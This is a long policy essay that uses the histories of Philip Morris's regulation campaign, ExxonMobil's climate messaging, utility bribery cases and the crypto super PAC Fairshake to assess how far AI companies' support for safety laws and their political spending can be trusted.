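In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates US medicines, claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled in their favor. Shortly afterward, Philip Morris, then the world's largest tobacco company, began calling for FDA regulation.

For *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone (2005) read about 3,000 company documents to find out why Philip Morris wanted to be regulated. The company was worried about its bad reputation, which was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. It also expected some kind of regulation, and thought the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic one. Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told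 stock analysts in 1999 that the company's image work was meant to "construct a platform of credibility".

The company tested how people would react. In 12 focus groups, participants found it more plausible that Philip Morris wanted regulation for business reasons than for moral ones. In a national poll in March 2001, the share of adults with an unfavorable view of the company fell from 50% to 35% after they learned that it supported FDA regulation. Evidently, people can suspect a company's motives and still like it better for asking to be regulated.

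That poll is the closest the tobacco record comes to measuring what a company gains by campaigning for safety rules. It was a private poll by an interested party, and it measured whether people liked the company, not whether they believed what it said. But it suggests that Anthropic's support for stricter AI laws could improve its reputation whatever its motives, so a better reputation would be weak evidence that the support is sincere.

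In the same poll, 63% agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. Regulation can thus reassure the public without the company itself having to claim that its product is safe. For cigarettes, that impression would have been false, since McDaniel and Malone found no scientific basis at the time for thinking that removing certain ingredients reduced harm. Government tests of AI models might find faults that developers could then fix, which would justify some extra confidence. A law that only required companies to file reports could raise confidence just as much without any faults being fixed.

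Philip Morris published a white paper in March 2001 on the regulation it favored, but left out one of the company's main conditions. The preemption clause of the 1965 Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act stopped states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had interpreted it as blocking some lawsuits against the industry. Staff of Senator Bill Frist, a Republican, had drafted an FDA bill that would repeal the clause. John Scruggs, the company's chief lobbyist, told them that Philip Morris would do all it could to kill any bill that did so.

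Philip Morris also hid its part in the bills it supported. In June 2001 Parrish told The Washington Post that the company did not back a House bill by Tom Davis, another Republican. Yet a public relations firm working with Philip Morris appears to have drafted Davis's talking points and a letter asking his colleagues to sponsor the bill. Other tobacco companies opposed the legislation, and a Philip Morris lawyer told a congressman that their opposition helped, because it kept the effort from looking "pro-tobacco". Opposition from rivals is therefore poor evidence that a rule would burden the company that supports it, and that applies to Leading the Future's opposition to the laws Anthropic supports.

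### Whether to accept the company's help

Health groups argued over whether to work with Philip Morris. The company had planned to divide them, according to *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), UCSF's summary of McDaniel and Malone's work. In 2001 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids attacked the Davis bill, which they thought would let a company escape an order to change its ingredients by claiming that smokers no longer liked the taste.

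By 2004 all four groups and Philip Morris supported a broader bill, but it failed in Congress. A Philip Morris executive then claimed publicly that the company had "partnered" with the health groups, and they wrote to demand that it stop calling itself their partner. The groups wanted the law but found it hard to support it without lending the company their credibility.

In June 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, with the endorsement of Altria, Philip Morris's parent company. The table compares it with what the company had wanted in 2001. The details of the act come from Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*

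| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted | The 2009 act |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on packs | Text only, covering 25% of the pack | Large graphic warnings on front and back |
| State and local power | Keep the 1965 preemption clause | States and cities may regulate tobacco advertising, but not the product itself |
| Nicotine | The FDA may not eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Marketing seen mostly by adults | No new limits | The FDA may restrict advertising and promotion |

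Philip Morris endorsed a law harsher than the one it had asked for, but Glantz and colleagues still thought the health groups had conceded too much. The act exempts tobacco products already on sale in February 2007 from premarket approval, and it gives the industry nonvoting seats on the committee that advises on new rules. In Yandle's theory, exempting existing products is a sign of a bootlegger's influence. Glantz and colleagues argued that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market, which Philip Morris led. By contrast, California's AI transparency law, which Anthropic supported, spares smaller developers.

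The critics themselves wrote that the health groups believed no bill could pass without a compromise with the industry. Glantz and colleagues responded by citing earlier compromises that had gone wrong. The 1965 law required a health warning on cigarette packs and, in exchange, barred state and local governments from controlling cigarette advertising for 44 years. In 1970 health advocates and the companies worked together to take cigarette ads off television and radio. That freed broadcasters from having to run free anti-smoking messages, which had affected consumers more than the ads had. The only clear success Glantz and colleagues found in Congress was the ban on smoking on airliners, which passed despite the industry's opposition.

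The warnings about the 2009 act came only weeks after the vote, so they were predictions. The 1965 law is better evidence, and it bears directly on the dispute between the AI networks. It was a weak national rule that did lasting damage because it also preempted state laws. No federal law prevented states from setting fire-safety standards for cigarettes, and they did so while the industry was blocking federal standards. This record suggests that whether an AI bill overrides state laws matters more than whether an AI company supports it.

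### "Think. Don't Smoke"

Philip Morris also issued a kind of warning with its "Think. Don't Smoke" television ads, which ran from 1998 to 2002 and showed model teenagers explaining why they had decided against smoking. In 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, a nonprofit created by the industry's 1998 settlement with 46 states, launched a rival campaign called "truth". Its ads showed rebellious teenagers exposing how the industry marketed cigarettes and hid their effects.

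Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to the truth*, surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds by telephone before the "truth" campaign began and again ten months into it. Teenagers who had seen "truth" ads held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes. Those who had seen the Philip Morris ads generally did not, and they were more open to the idea of smoking. Philip Morris replied that it was confident its ads conveyed the right message (Lawrence Journal-World, *Philip Morris campaign against teen smoking backfires, study finds*). The foundation that ran "truth" commissioned the study, so some doubt is reasonable.

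A later study, *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009), analyzed responses from 16,327 pupils who answered three surveys between 2000 and 2002. Following the same pupils over time makes it easier to separate an ad's effect from differences between teenagers who remember it and those who don't. The table gives the odds for pupils who often saw a campaign, relative to those who rarely did.

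| Outcome | "truth" | "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsmokers who came to intend to smoke soon | 52% lower | 76% higher |
| Nonsmokers who started smoking | 25% lower | No significant difference |
| Pupils at low risk who believed that one in three who start by 18 will die of it | About twice as high | 41% higher |

In the last row, pupils who were unlikely to smoke and already agreed with the company's ads came away with stronger beliefs about the danger, but pupils at high risk of smoking did not, which suggests the campaign did not simply backfire.

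Neither study shows that teenagers ignored the message *because* Philip Morris paid for it, since the two campaigns also differed in almost everything else. In a companion report for the foundation, also called *Getting to the Truth*, Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich (2002) point out that the company's ads left out addiction and long-term health effects. A vague warning would probably have done badly whoever paid for it. Davis and colleagues also relied on what pupils remembered seeing. The original plan was to increase "truth" advertising in randomly chosen communities, but the extra ads barely changed how many pupils noticed the campaign and made no significant difference to the outcomes.

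Philip Morris seems not to have cared much whether its anti-smoking ads worked. According to *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* (2025), tobacco companies never evaluated whether such ads reduced smoking, and instead tracked press coverage and their own image. People can judge any company's warnings by whether it checks their effect. An AI developer that means its warnings should want to know whether people understood the risk, and should publish specific facts that make its own product look worse.

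### Tobacco taxes on the ballot

AI super PACs' ads resemble the tobacco industry's campaigns on ballot measures more than its donations to politicians. In June 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 29, a tax of $1 a pack that would have paid for research on cancer and other tobacco-related diseases. In March, 67% of likely voters had supported it, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tobacco Cash Floods California Election; Results Still 'Too Close to Call'* (2012). After opponents ran an advertising campaign of about $47 million, it lost by 50.2% to 49.8%, or about 24,000 votes, in the final count kept by UC Law SF (2012).

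Nearly all the money went through a committee called Californians Against Out-of-Control Taxes & Spending, to which tobacco interests gave $46.3 million, according to Center for Health Journalism's *Tobacco Industry Wins Tax Battles*. Common Dreams credited the spending with changing the minds of 17% of voters, which is too confident because a March poll and a June primary don't measure the same people. The California Chamber of Commerce and anti-tax groups also opposed the tax, and the campaign's spokeswoman said that voters saw its flaws once they looked closely (Los Angeles Times' *Supporters admit defeat on Prop. 29 tobacco tax* (2012)). But most voters would have heard about those flaws from the ads, so the money probably mattered in a vote this close.

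In November 2016 the industry spent even more in California against Proposition 56, a tax of $2 a pack, and lost. Early returns were 63% to 37% in favor of the tax, according to Capital & Main's *After the Vote*. Voters in North Dakota, Colorado and Missouri rejected tobacco taxes the same day. The table's figures for the three states with a single measure come from Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tobacco Company Cash Crushes Tax Increases* (2017).

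| State, 2016 | Opponents raised | Supporters raised | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $71.3M | $35.5M | 2 to 1 | Passed |
| Colorado | $18.2M | $2.5M | 7 to 1 | Failed |
| North Dakota | $3.6M | $21,691 | 166 to 1 | Failed |

The pattern suggests that supporters need enough money for voters to hear them but don't need to match the industry's spending, though three states are too few to prove this. Michael Siegel, a public health professor at Boston University, says California's supporters could also tell voters exactly where the revenue would go, which was to the state's health insurance program for people on low incomes. That weakened the industry's argument that the tax was a "blank check". Differences between the voters in a November presidential election and those in a June primary may also explain part of the change from 2012.

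None of these campaigns depended on anyone believing a tobacco company about smoking. In North Dakota, opponents of the tax shifted the debate from health to how the state would spend the money and whether it was fair to tax only smokers. Their leader, Mike Rud, acknowledged that some residents had questioned the amount of tobacco money in such a small state, but the tax still failed. A company that has lost its credibility on safety can therefore still win a vote about safety policy by arguing about something else. Think Big's ad against Alex Bores similarly attacked state rules instead of claiming that AI was safe.

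Missouri had two competing tobacco taxes on the ballot, and R.J. Reynolds supported the larger one because it would make smaller companies pay more. Both taxes failed. In 2020 Altria stayed out of a Colorado tobacco tax vote after insisting on a minimum price of $7 a pack, according to KFF Health News' *Only a Smokescreen?*, which cites emails reported by The Colorado Sun. A minimum price hurts makers of discount cigarettes, who funded the opposition and sued. Voters approved the tax by two to one.

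Altria also stayed out of Oregon's tax vote that year, even though Oregon set no minimum price, so the concession in Colorado may not be why it stayed out of Colorado's. Altria's gain from the Colorado law did not make the law bad for health. The American Cancer Society's campaign arm supports minimum prices because higher cigarette prices reduce smoking.

### How tobacco differs from AI

Tobacco companies denied a harm that scientists had established. Through the 1980s they routinely denied that nicotine was addictive, and in 1997 Philip Morris conceded only that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, an analysis of the company's documents. Because the companies denied the danger, distrusting them made people believe in it more strongly, and the "truth" anti-smoking campaign deliberately used that distrust.

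With AI, that is true only of companies' assurances, because people who stop believing a company's warnings may decide that AI is less dangerous. Activists who copy the "truth" campaign and attack AI companies for their political spending could reduce the public's fear of AI as well as its trust in the companies, unless they also give people independent evidence of the risks.

In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, also ruled that Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and other tobacco companies had committed fraud and violated racketeering law. Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022), in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*, count 145 distinct acts of racketeering in the ruling. An appeals court agreed in 2009 that the companies had known their statements were false. No court has made a comparable finding about an AI developer's safety claims. People have far better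 reasons to distrust tobacco companies than their campaign donations, so the industry's poor reputation can't show how political spending affects trust.

McDaniel and Malone could see the company's private polls and its lobbyist's account of his threat only because the 1998 settlement had opened the files. Voters in 2001 had the white paper, which did not mention preemption. For AI companies, the public has official statements and a few leaks, such as Greg Brockman's message to OpenAI's staff. Outsiders can still ask a company that supports regulation which clauses would make it oppose a bill. An honest answer from Philip Morris in 2001 would have revealed more than its white paper did.

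## Energy companies: campaign money and the partisan divide over climate

Oil companies, like tobacco companies, paid to cast doubt on a danger that their own scientists had described. With climate change, belief in the danger also came to depend on political party. If belief in the dangers of AI split the same way, about half the public might discount a safety warning no matter who gave it.

### How a warning became a party badge

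Most people cannot check climate science for themselves. According to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), they instead follow signals from their party and the media they prefer. Once one party's leaders adopt a warning, the other party's supporters start to hear it as an opponent's claim, and accepting it can put them at odds with their friends. People then accept or reject the warning largely to match their side.

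The table comes from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports a March 2026 poll. The first two columns show the share who blamed rising temperatures more on human pollution than on natural changes. The last two show the average share who worried "a great deal" about warming.

| | Human cause, 2001 | Human cause, 2026 | Great worry, 2009–2016 | Great worry, since 2017 |
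|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% | 49% | 69% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% | 29% | 45% |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% | 15% | 11% |

The gap between the parties on the cause of warming grew from 20 points to 62. Both parties moved, Republicans somewhat further than Democrats.

Gallup's series starts too late to show opinion before the industry's campaign, because Mobil was already running advertisements on climate change in 1989. After 12 years of these ads, most Republicans still blamed human activity for climate change, and most of the partisan gap opened later. This is evidence that the ads did not directly change Republicans' minds, though they could have done so slowly through politicians and commentators who repeated their arguments.

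Democrats and Republicans disagree less about whether the climate is changing than about whether the federal government should do more about it. In a 2025 survey, 89% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the climate was changing, according to NCSE's *Are younger Republicans warming up to climate change?* In March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the government should do more, and that gap had not fallen below 51 points in the decade that Pew had asked the question (Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026)). Different pollsters asked these questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that party matters most when an answer implies regulating someone. For AI, that would make policy claims more vulnerable to partisan division than warnings.

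### Leaders, media and money

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, blame party leaders, particularly Democrats, for climate skepticism. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of skepticism from 1986 to 2014 and used software to track news coverage over the same years. Even among Republicans, skepticism moved with statements by party leaders, especially Democrats. Democratic calls for action seem to have made Republicans more doubtful. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to check that the statements could cause the doubt.

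Other changes in the same period weaken the historical part of that evidence. Conservative media grew, and a deep recession came just before belief in human-caused warming reached its low of 50% in 2010.

Many conservatives reject the scientific consensus on both evolution and climate change. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that conservatives who followed the news more closely doubted climate change more, while following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. So a general distrust of scientists can't explain the climate result, and the doubt seems to have come from political messages.

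Most people get those messages through the media, which makes it hard to separate leaders' influence from the media's. The econometrician Magnus found that social pressure shaped American climate opinion much more than media did. In his model, complete Republican control of all media would slightly raise concern in Democratic counties. The two findings are compatible if people learn their party's position from the news and keep to it because of their neighbors.

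Whether industry money caused the divide is harder to test. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?*, Merkley and Stecula write that there is relatively little evidence that the industry's misinformation reached or influenced the public directly. George Marshall, founder of the charity Climate Outreach, replies that oil companies and libertarian think tanks supplied the story that others told. He adds that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist full of caveats.

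Both can be right. The evidence for leaders' influence is stronger, but it starts with what leaders said, so it doesn't show where they got their arguments or who helped them into office. Polls from 2026 are also inconclusive. Under a Republican administration that cast doubt on climate change, the share of Republicans who thought news reports exaggerated it fell from 78% to 71% in a year, as expected if they had been reacting against Democrats in power. But the share who worried a great deal about it also fell, to a record low of 6%.

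For AI, the politicians who take up a company's warning may therefore matter more than the company's donations. The conservative group that warned Kansans about Bernie Sanders regulating AI was tying AI safeguards to a left-wing senator. Merkley and Stecula think cues of this kind drove Republicans away from climate science.

### Money that followed votes

Oil companies would share the blame for what party leaders did if they bought politicians' votes. Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020), in *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, tested whether contributions influenced votes, using data on members of Congress from 1990 to 2018. They matched each member's oil and gas contributions with a score from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members' votes from 0 to 100. For each of 14 pairs of consecutive elections, they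 estimated whether a low score predicted more money in the next cycle and whether money predicted a lower score.

Lower scores predicted more money in 13 of the 14 pairs. On average, a member whose score was 10 points lower received $1,700 more in the next cycle. The difference was largest in 2016, at $5,400. More money predicted lower scores in only two pairs. Averaged over all 14, an extra $10,000 was associated with a drop of about a tenth of a point.

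Goldberg and colleagues conclude that the companies mostly rewarded members who had already voted their way. Monardi and Glantz had found that tobacco money and policy influenced each other. The two results may differ because Goldberg's study covers many more years.

One important gap in the study is that its models include only money and votes, not party. The Republican share of oil and gas money rose from 63% in 1990 to 88% in 2018, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Finds Statistical Correlation Between Voting Records & Campaign Cash* (2020). A company that shifted its giving toward Republicans, whose scores were low, would produce much the same pattern without looking at anyone's voting record. Another important gap is that the study covers only members who stayed in office, so it can't detect money that changes who gets elected. The AI networks spent most of their money on primaries,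 where influencing who gets elected is the main effect it could have.

Rewarding votes can also do harm, because other legislators can see who gets the money, and a donor who reliably gives after helpful votes doesn't need to make a deal beforehand. Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores may have shown legislators that they could also be punished, since it targeted him for a law he wrote. Goldberg and colleagues think their result probably extends to the technology industry, but they did not test this.

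The shift from 63% to 88% is a sign of partisan alignment. Companies may have left the Democrats because Democrats had turned to climate action, in which case the divide came first and the donations perhaps deepened it. Leading the Future already spent more to support Republicans than to support Democrats in 2026, and a steady rise in the Republican share over several elections would be a warning sign for the AI industry.

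### What Exxon knew and what it advertised

As early as 1980, Exxon noted in a communications plan, quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, that future decisions on carbon dioxide "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion".

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared what ExxonMobil wrote for different audiences. They read 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company, including internal papers, scientific articles and 36 paid opinion-style advertisements in The New York Times. They recorded whether each one accepted or doubted that climate change was real and caused by humans. To be fair to the company, they treated doubts that warming was real as reasonable up to 1990 and doubts about human causes as reasonable up to 1995, the years when the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion.

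About 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change, but only 12% of the advertisements did, and 81% of the advertisements expressed doubt. An internal document from 1979 described a widely held theory that fossil fuels would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050".

ExxonMobil pointed to more than 50 scientific papers as proof that it had never hidden its research. *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) calls this a straw man, because Supran and Oreskes had accused the company of misleading the public, not of hiding research. The distinction is important because newspaper readers encountered doubt about climate change even though Exxon's scientists had published their views in scientific journals.

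ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup criticized the study in the journal that had published it. Swarup (2020), in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, objected that the study covered less than 3% of the companies' advertisements in the newspaper. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, replied that at most 4% of the advertisements took any position on climate change, so the question required a small sample. They then checked 1,448 advertisements and found that the result held.

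Swarup's other, stronger objection was that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, so if Exxon did the research while Mobil placed the ads, neither company necessarily contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes replied with a 1983 Mobil report showing that Mobil also knew of the scientific concern. The report mentioned "considerable scientific uncertainty", which was fair in 1983 but does little to justify ads that ran until 2004.

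Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Swarup cited a critical review without disclosing that ExxonMobil had hired its author to write it. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the original study, and Supran and Oreskes earned fees for speaking and writing about it. But the gap between 83% and 12% is too large for a few disputed classifications to explain.

Exxon's scientific papers were public all along, so comparing them with its advertising did not require a lawsuit to open company files. Outsiders could make the same comparison for AI by checking what a developer writes about a model's dangers in its technical reports against its advertising and against ads by the groups it funds.

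### Support for a tax that could not pass

By 2021, ExxonMobil publicly accepted the risk of climate change and supported a carbon tax. In June of that year, Britain's Channel 4 broadcast an interview that Greenpeace activists, posing as recruiters, had secretly recorded with Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. McCoy told them there was no appetite for a carbon tax and that the company knew it. "But it gives us a talking point," he said, according to OE Digital's *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy*.

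McCoy also admitted that the company had fought "some of the science" and joined "shadow groups" that opposed early climate efforts (House Oversight Committee (2021)). He described lobbying senators to weaken the climate parts of President Biden's infrastructure plan and said he spoke to Senator Joe Manchin's office every week (Michigan Public (2021)).

Darren Woods, the chief executive, apologized, called the remarks "disturbing and inaccurate" and repeated the company's support for carbon pricing. McCoy also apologized for his comments and for falling for the deception. He may have exaggerated his cunning because he thought he was being interviewed for a job, but he had been a senior lobbyist at the company since 2014 and was describing his own work.

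ExxonMobil was still asking for a carbon price that December, according to S&P Global (2021), which noted that Democrats regarded the tax as politically risky. The request proves little about whether the company wanted the tax, since it had almost nothing to lose by supporting it as long as Congress was unlikely to pass it.

Erik Oswald, who ran the company's low-carbon business, acknowledged in the Washington Examiner's *Exxon Mobil’s Erik Oswald looks to prove credibility on carbon tax support* that McCoy's recorded comments had "frustrated" its efforts to win a carbon tax, but he insisted that its support was genuine. His account is rare direct evidence of a company losing credibility on a policy claim. However, the damage came from a colleague's statement that the claim was insincere, not from a campaign donation, whose motive listeners would have to guess.

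In economic theory, a company's support for a rule that would cost it money is a sign of sincerity. The carbon tax shows that the rule must also have a real chance of passing. Anthropic supported a California transparency law that passed, so its support had consequences. It has also called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. That power would restrict Anthropic more than the transparency law does, but calling for it has little consequence for the company until Congress is close to granting it. The same applies to OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety requirements and to the "strong and smart guardrails" that Leading the Future says it wants. In each case, what the company or network does when a specific bill comes up for a vote is better evidence of its sincerity.

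### Two utilities and their regulators

An electric utility can gain a great deal from a few state officials, because they decide what it may charge. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, funded a $60 million scheme to win power for Larry Householder, a Republican state legislator. Much of the money went through Generation Now, a nonprofit that did not disclose its donors. The money helped elect Householder's allies, who made him speaker of the Ohio House in 2019. That year he pushed through House Bill 6, which included a $1 billion bailout of two aging nuclear plants affiliated with FirstEnergy. Money from the scheme then funded dirty tricks against a campaign to repeal the law.

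FirstEnergy also paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before the governor made him the state's chief utility regulator. Prosecutors allege that Randazzo helped draft the bill in return, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026).

In 2021 legislators repealed the nuclear subsidies, but not the law's cuts to renewable energy and efficiency requirements. FirstEnergy agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. A judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison. The Supreme Court let his conviction stand in April 2026, and he then planned to seek a presidential pardon (AP 2026). Randazzo died by suicide while facing charges. The trial of two former FirstEnergy executives ended in March 2026 without a verdict, partly because jurors could not agree whether Randazzo was a public official when he received the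 money. A grand jury indicted both men again in June.

Householder argued that the First Amendment protected him because he had only kept a campaign promise. *Supreme Court won’t hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case* reports that the Justice Department replied that the Constitution does not protect an exchange of "dollars for political favors". The crime was therefore the exchange, whereas the complaint against Leading the Future concerns the naming of contractors.

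Voters can rarely see a bargain, though. They see money and then a helpful vote, so a case like this gives them a reason to suspect lawful spending as well. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *HB 6 Case Shows Cost of Utility-Driven Energy Policy* (2026) warns against energy policy "built around utility interests instead of customers". Manufacturers use a lot of electricity and would want cheaper power regardless of the scandal, but House Bill 6 gave them a much better argument. The case damaged trust in how Ohio makes energy law, but it had no bearing on whether the nuclear plants were safe.

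Arizona voters elect the commission that regulates Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest electric utility. In the 2014 Republican primary, groups believed to be linked to APS spent more than $1 million to defeat two candidates backed by the rooftop solar industry. The winners, Tom Forese and Doug Little, denied knowing about the funding. The Arizona Daily Star reported that APS would neither confirm nor deny the links but defended its right to contribute. Its parent company, Pinnacle West, did not disclose until 2019 that it had put more than $10 million into groups active in the 2014 elections.

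By then the two men's four-year terms were over. In office they had made decisions about a company that many people suspected of having gotten them elected. Even if they knew nothing, they could not prove it, and only APS could have settled the matter. The same could happen to candidates whom Public First or Build American AI supports with money from unnamed donors.

By 2026 party loyalty had also become an issue in the commission's technical decisions, even among Republicans. APS had closed its Cholla coal plant, saying that upgrades to meet federal rules would cost $2 billion. Ralph Heap, a Republican candidate for the commission, blamed the sitting commissioners for the closure and accused his opponents of accepting the "Green New Deal", a label for Democratic clean energy policies (KJZZ, 2026). All five commissioners were Republicans (Guides.vote, *Nonpartisan Voters Guide to the 2026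 Arizona Corporation Commission*, 2026), and APS planned to convert the plant to natural gas. Heap won a place on the November ballot.

### Who gave the warning

Independent scientists warned the public about climate change, while the oil companies mostly played it down. As with tobacco, discrediting the companies therefore did not weaken the warning. With AI, many of the researchers best placed to confirm a warning work for the companies that issue it.

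The climate warning still became a partisan issue, even though most climate scientists had no product to sell and funded no candidates. The share of Republicans who accepted human-caused warming fell by almost half. AI companies that stayed out of elections would avoid one reason for distrust, but politicians could still turn their warnings into a party cause.

The AI industry's divisions offer some protection against a similar partisan divide. Oil and gas money moved heavily toward one party, whereas rival AI companies and investors fund efforts to promote opposing policies and support candidates in both parties. That makes it harder for voters to associate a view on AI with a party.

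But the climate divide also formed slowly. The gap over the cause of warming widened by less than two points a year on average, and the AI networks are little more than a year old. In September 2026 the parties were seven points apart on whether AI policy should put safety before innovation, a smaller gap than on climate in 2001. It would have been hard to predict from the 2001 polls how far apart the parties would be on climate 25 years later.

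## Crypto companies: a campaign fund copied by the AI industry

The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, registered with the FEC in 2023, and by July 2025 Congress had passed a law the industry wanted. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method. The two share a spokesman, Josh Vlasto, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are among the largest donors to both. Fairshake's record is therefore the best available guide to what the AI networks' spending might achieve.

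### How the fund works

Fairshake raises a very large sum early and publicizes it. It had collected about $92 million by the end of February 2024, according to *Fairshake*, a profile by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The biggest donors included Coinbase (a cryptocurrency exchange), Ripple Labs (a payments company), and Andreessen Horowitz. Two sister committees, Defend American Jobs and Protect Progress, support Republicans and Democrats respectively.

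The fund gives modest help to many friendly candidates and spends heavily against a few critics. In a New Yorker article quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror*, a person familiar with the fund described its message to anti-crypto politicians as "we will tear you apart". The attacks may be meant partly as a warning to other legislators, as with Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores.

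The attacks seldom mention crypto. In early 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. The ads portrayed her as a fake, an actor and a hypocrite, according to The Columbian's *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary*. One accused her of taking campaign cash "despite her claims" (CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024)).

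Mueller (2025) points out in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* that Porter had taken no real position on crypto. She was close to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the industry's best-known critic, and after Porter came a distant third, Fairshake boasted that this alliance had "ended her career in Congress". Porter might well have lost anyway, given how far behind she finished.

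### The 2024 record

Crypto groups spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024. They used well over a third of it to defeat Porter and Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and criticized the industry. Defend American Jobs spent $40.13 million to help Brown's Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, who won. Tim Scott, the Republican who took over Brown's committee, later said that the industry had "literally" put Moreno in the Senate.

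Scott may be right, since Brown lost by less than four points. But Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same day, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate despite the attack.

Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 91% of its races. Much of that record came from choosing safe candidates. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, and forecasters gave 27 of them at least a 90% chance of winning, according to White.

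Mueller found that Fairshake's committees spent money in 65 races, and that AIPAC, its staff or its super PAC had also given or spent money in 61 of them. A person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's discussions told Mueller that the group entered some races "largely to get the headline", because AIPAC's involvement suggested a sure win. Fairshake called the story false and said the group considers only candidates' support for crypto policy.

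Some overlap was inevitable, because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates that year. About 470 seats were up for election, so it endorsed someone in at most 77% of the races, and 65 races chosen at random would have included about 50 of those. The actual figure was 61, but Mueller also counted donations by AIPAC's employees, which could account for some of the difference.

### Whether the money caused the stablecoin law

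A stablecoin is a crypto token designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on July 18, 2025, requires companies that issue stablecoins to back each one with dollars or other low-risk assets. CNBC presented the law as the result of Fairshake's spending and described AI companies as using the same strategy.

Ferguson and colleagues tested this claim most directly, relating votes on the act to money from crypto interests, the wealth of each district and legislators' ideology. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Move Fast and Break Everything*, a summary of that work, reports that each extra $1,000 raised the odds of a yes vote by 0.2%. That compounds to about 22% for $100,000, which would move a legislator from a 50% chance of voting yes to about 55%. A 1% increase in households earning more than $200,000 raised the odds by 7.4%, as much as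 about $36,000 in crypto money.

The estimate has the same weakness as the tobacco studies, because crypto donors prefer to give to legislators who already support crypto. Controlling for ideology only partly fixes this, since legislators with similar ideologies can differ on crypto.

Maryland's 2024 Democratic Senate primary provides better evidence of influence. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, both leading candidates, Angela Alsobrooks and David Trone, quickly took up crypto policy after Fairshake signaled that it might repeat its California tactics there. Within days, Alsobrooks had answered a questionnaire from Stand With Crypto. She admitted that she had never traded crypto but agreed with the group's talking points. She won the seat and co-sponsored the GENIUS Act. The candidates' timing is hard to explain without Fairshake's threat,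 which cost the fund almost nothing.

But the law probably didn't depend on such conversions. The Senate passed it 68 to 30, with votes from 18 Democrats. Talking Points Memo's *Senate Passes Massive Cryptocurrency Bill, Ignoring Risk To Financial System* lists them. Fairshake had spent about $20 million helping Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff had benefited from the attack on Porter, and Alsobrooks had faced the threat. If all four had voted no, the bill would still have had 64 votes, and it needed 60 to clear the Senate's procedural hurdles. To decide the outcome, Fairshake's money would have had to change the votes of nine Democrats, most of whom it had neither rescued nor attacked.

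Crypto also had supporters in both parties before the 2024 election. In May 2024 the Senate voted 60–38 to repeal an accounting rule that made it expensive for financial institutions to hold crypto, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, voted for repeal (Fortune (2024)). The House passed a broader crypto bill the same month by 279 to 136. The November victories came too late to influence these votes, but fear of the industry's campaign spending could have, because Porter had lost in March.

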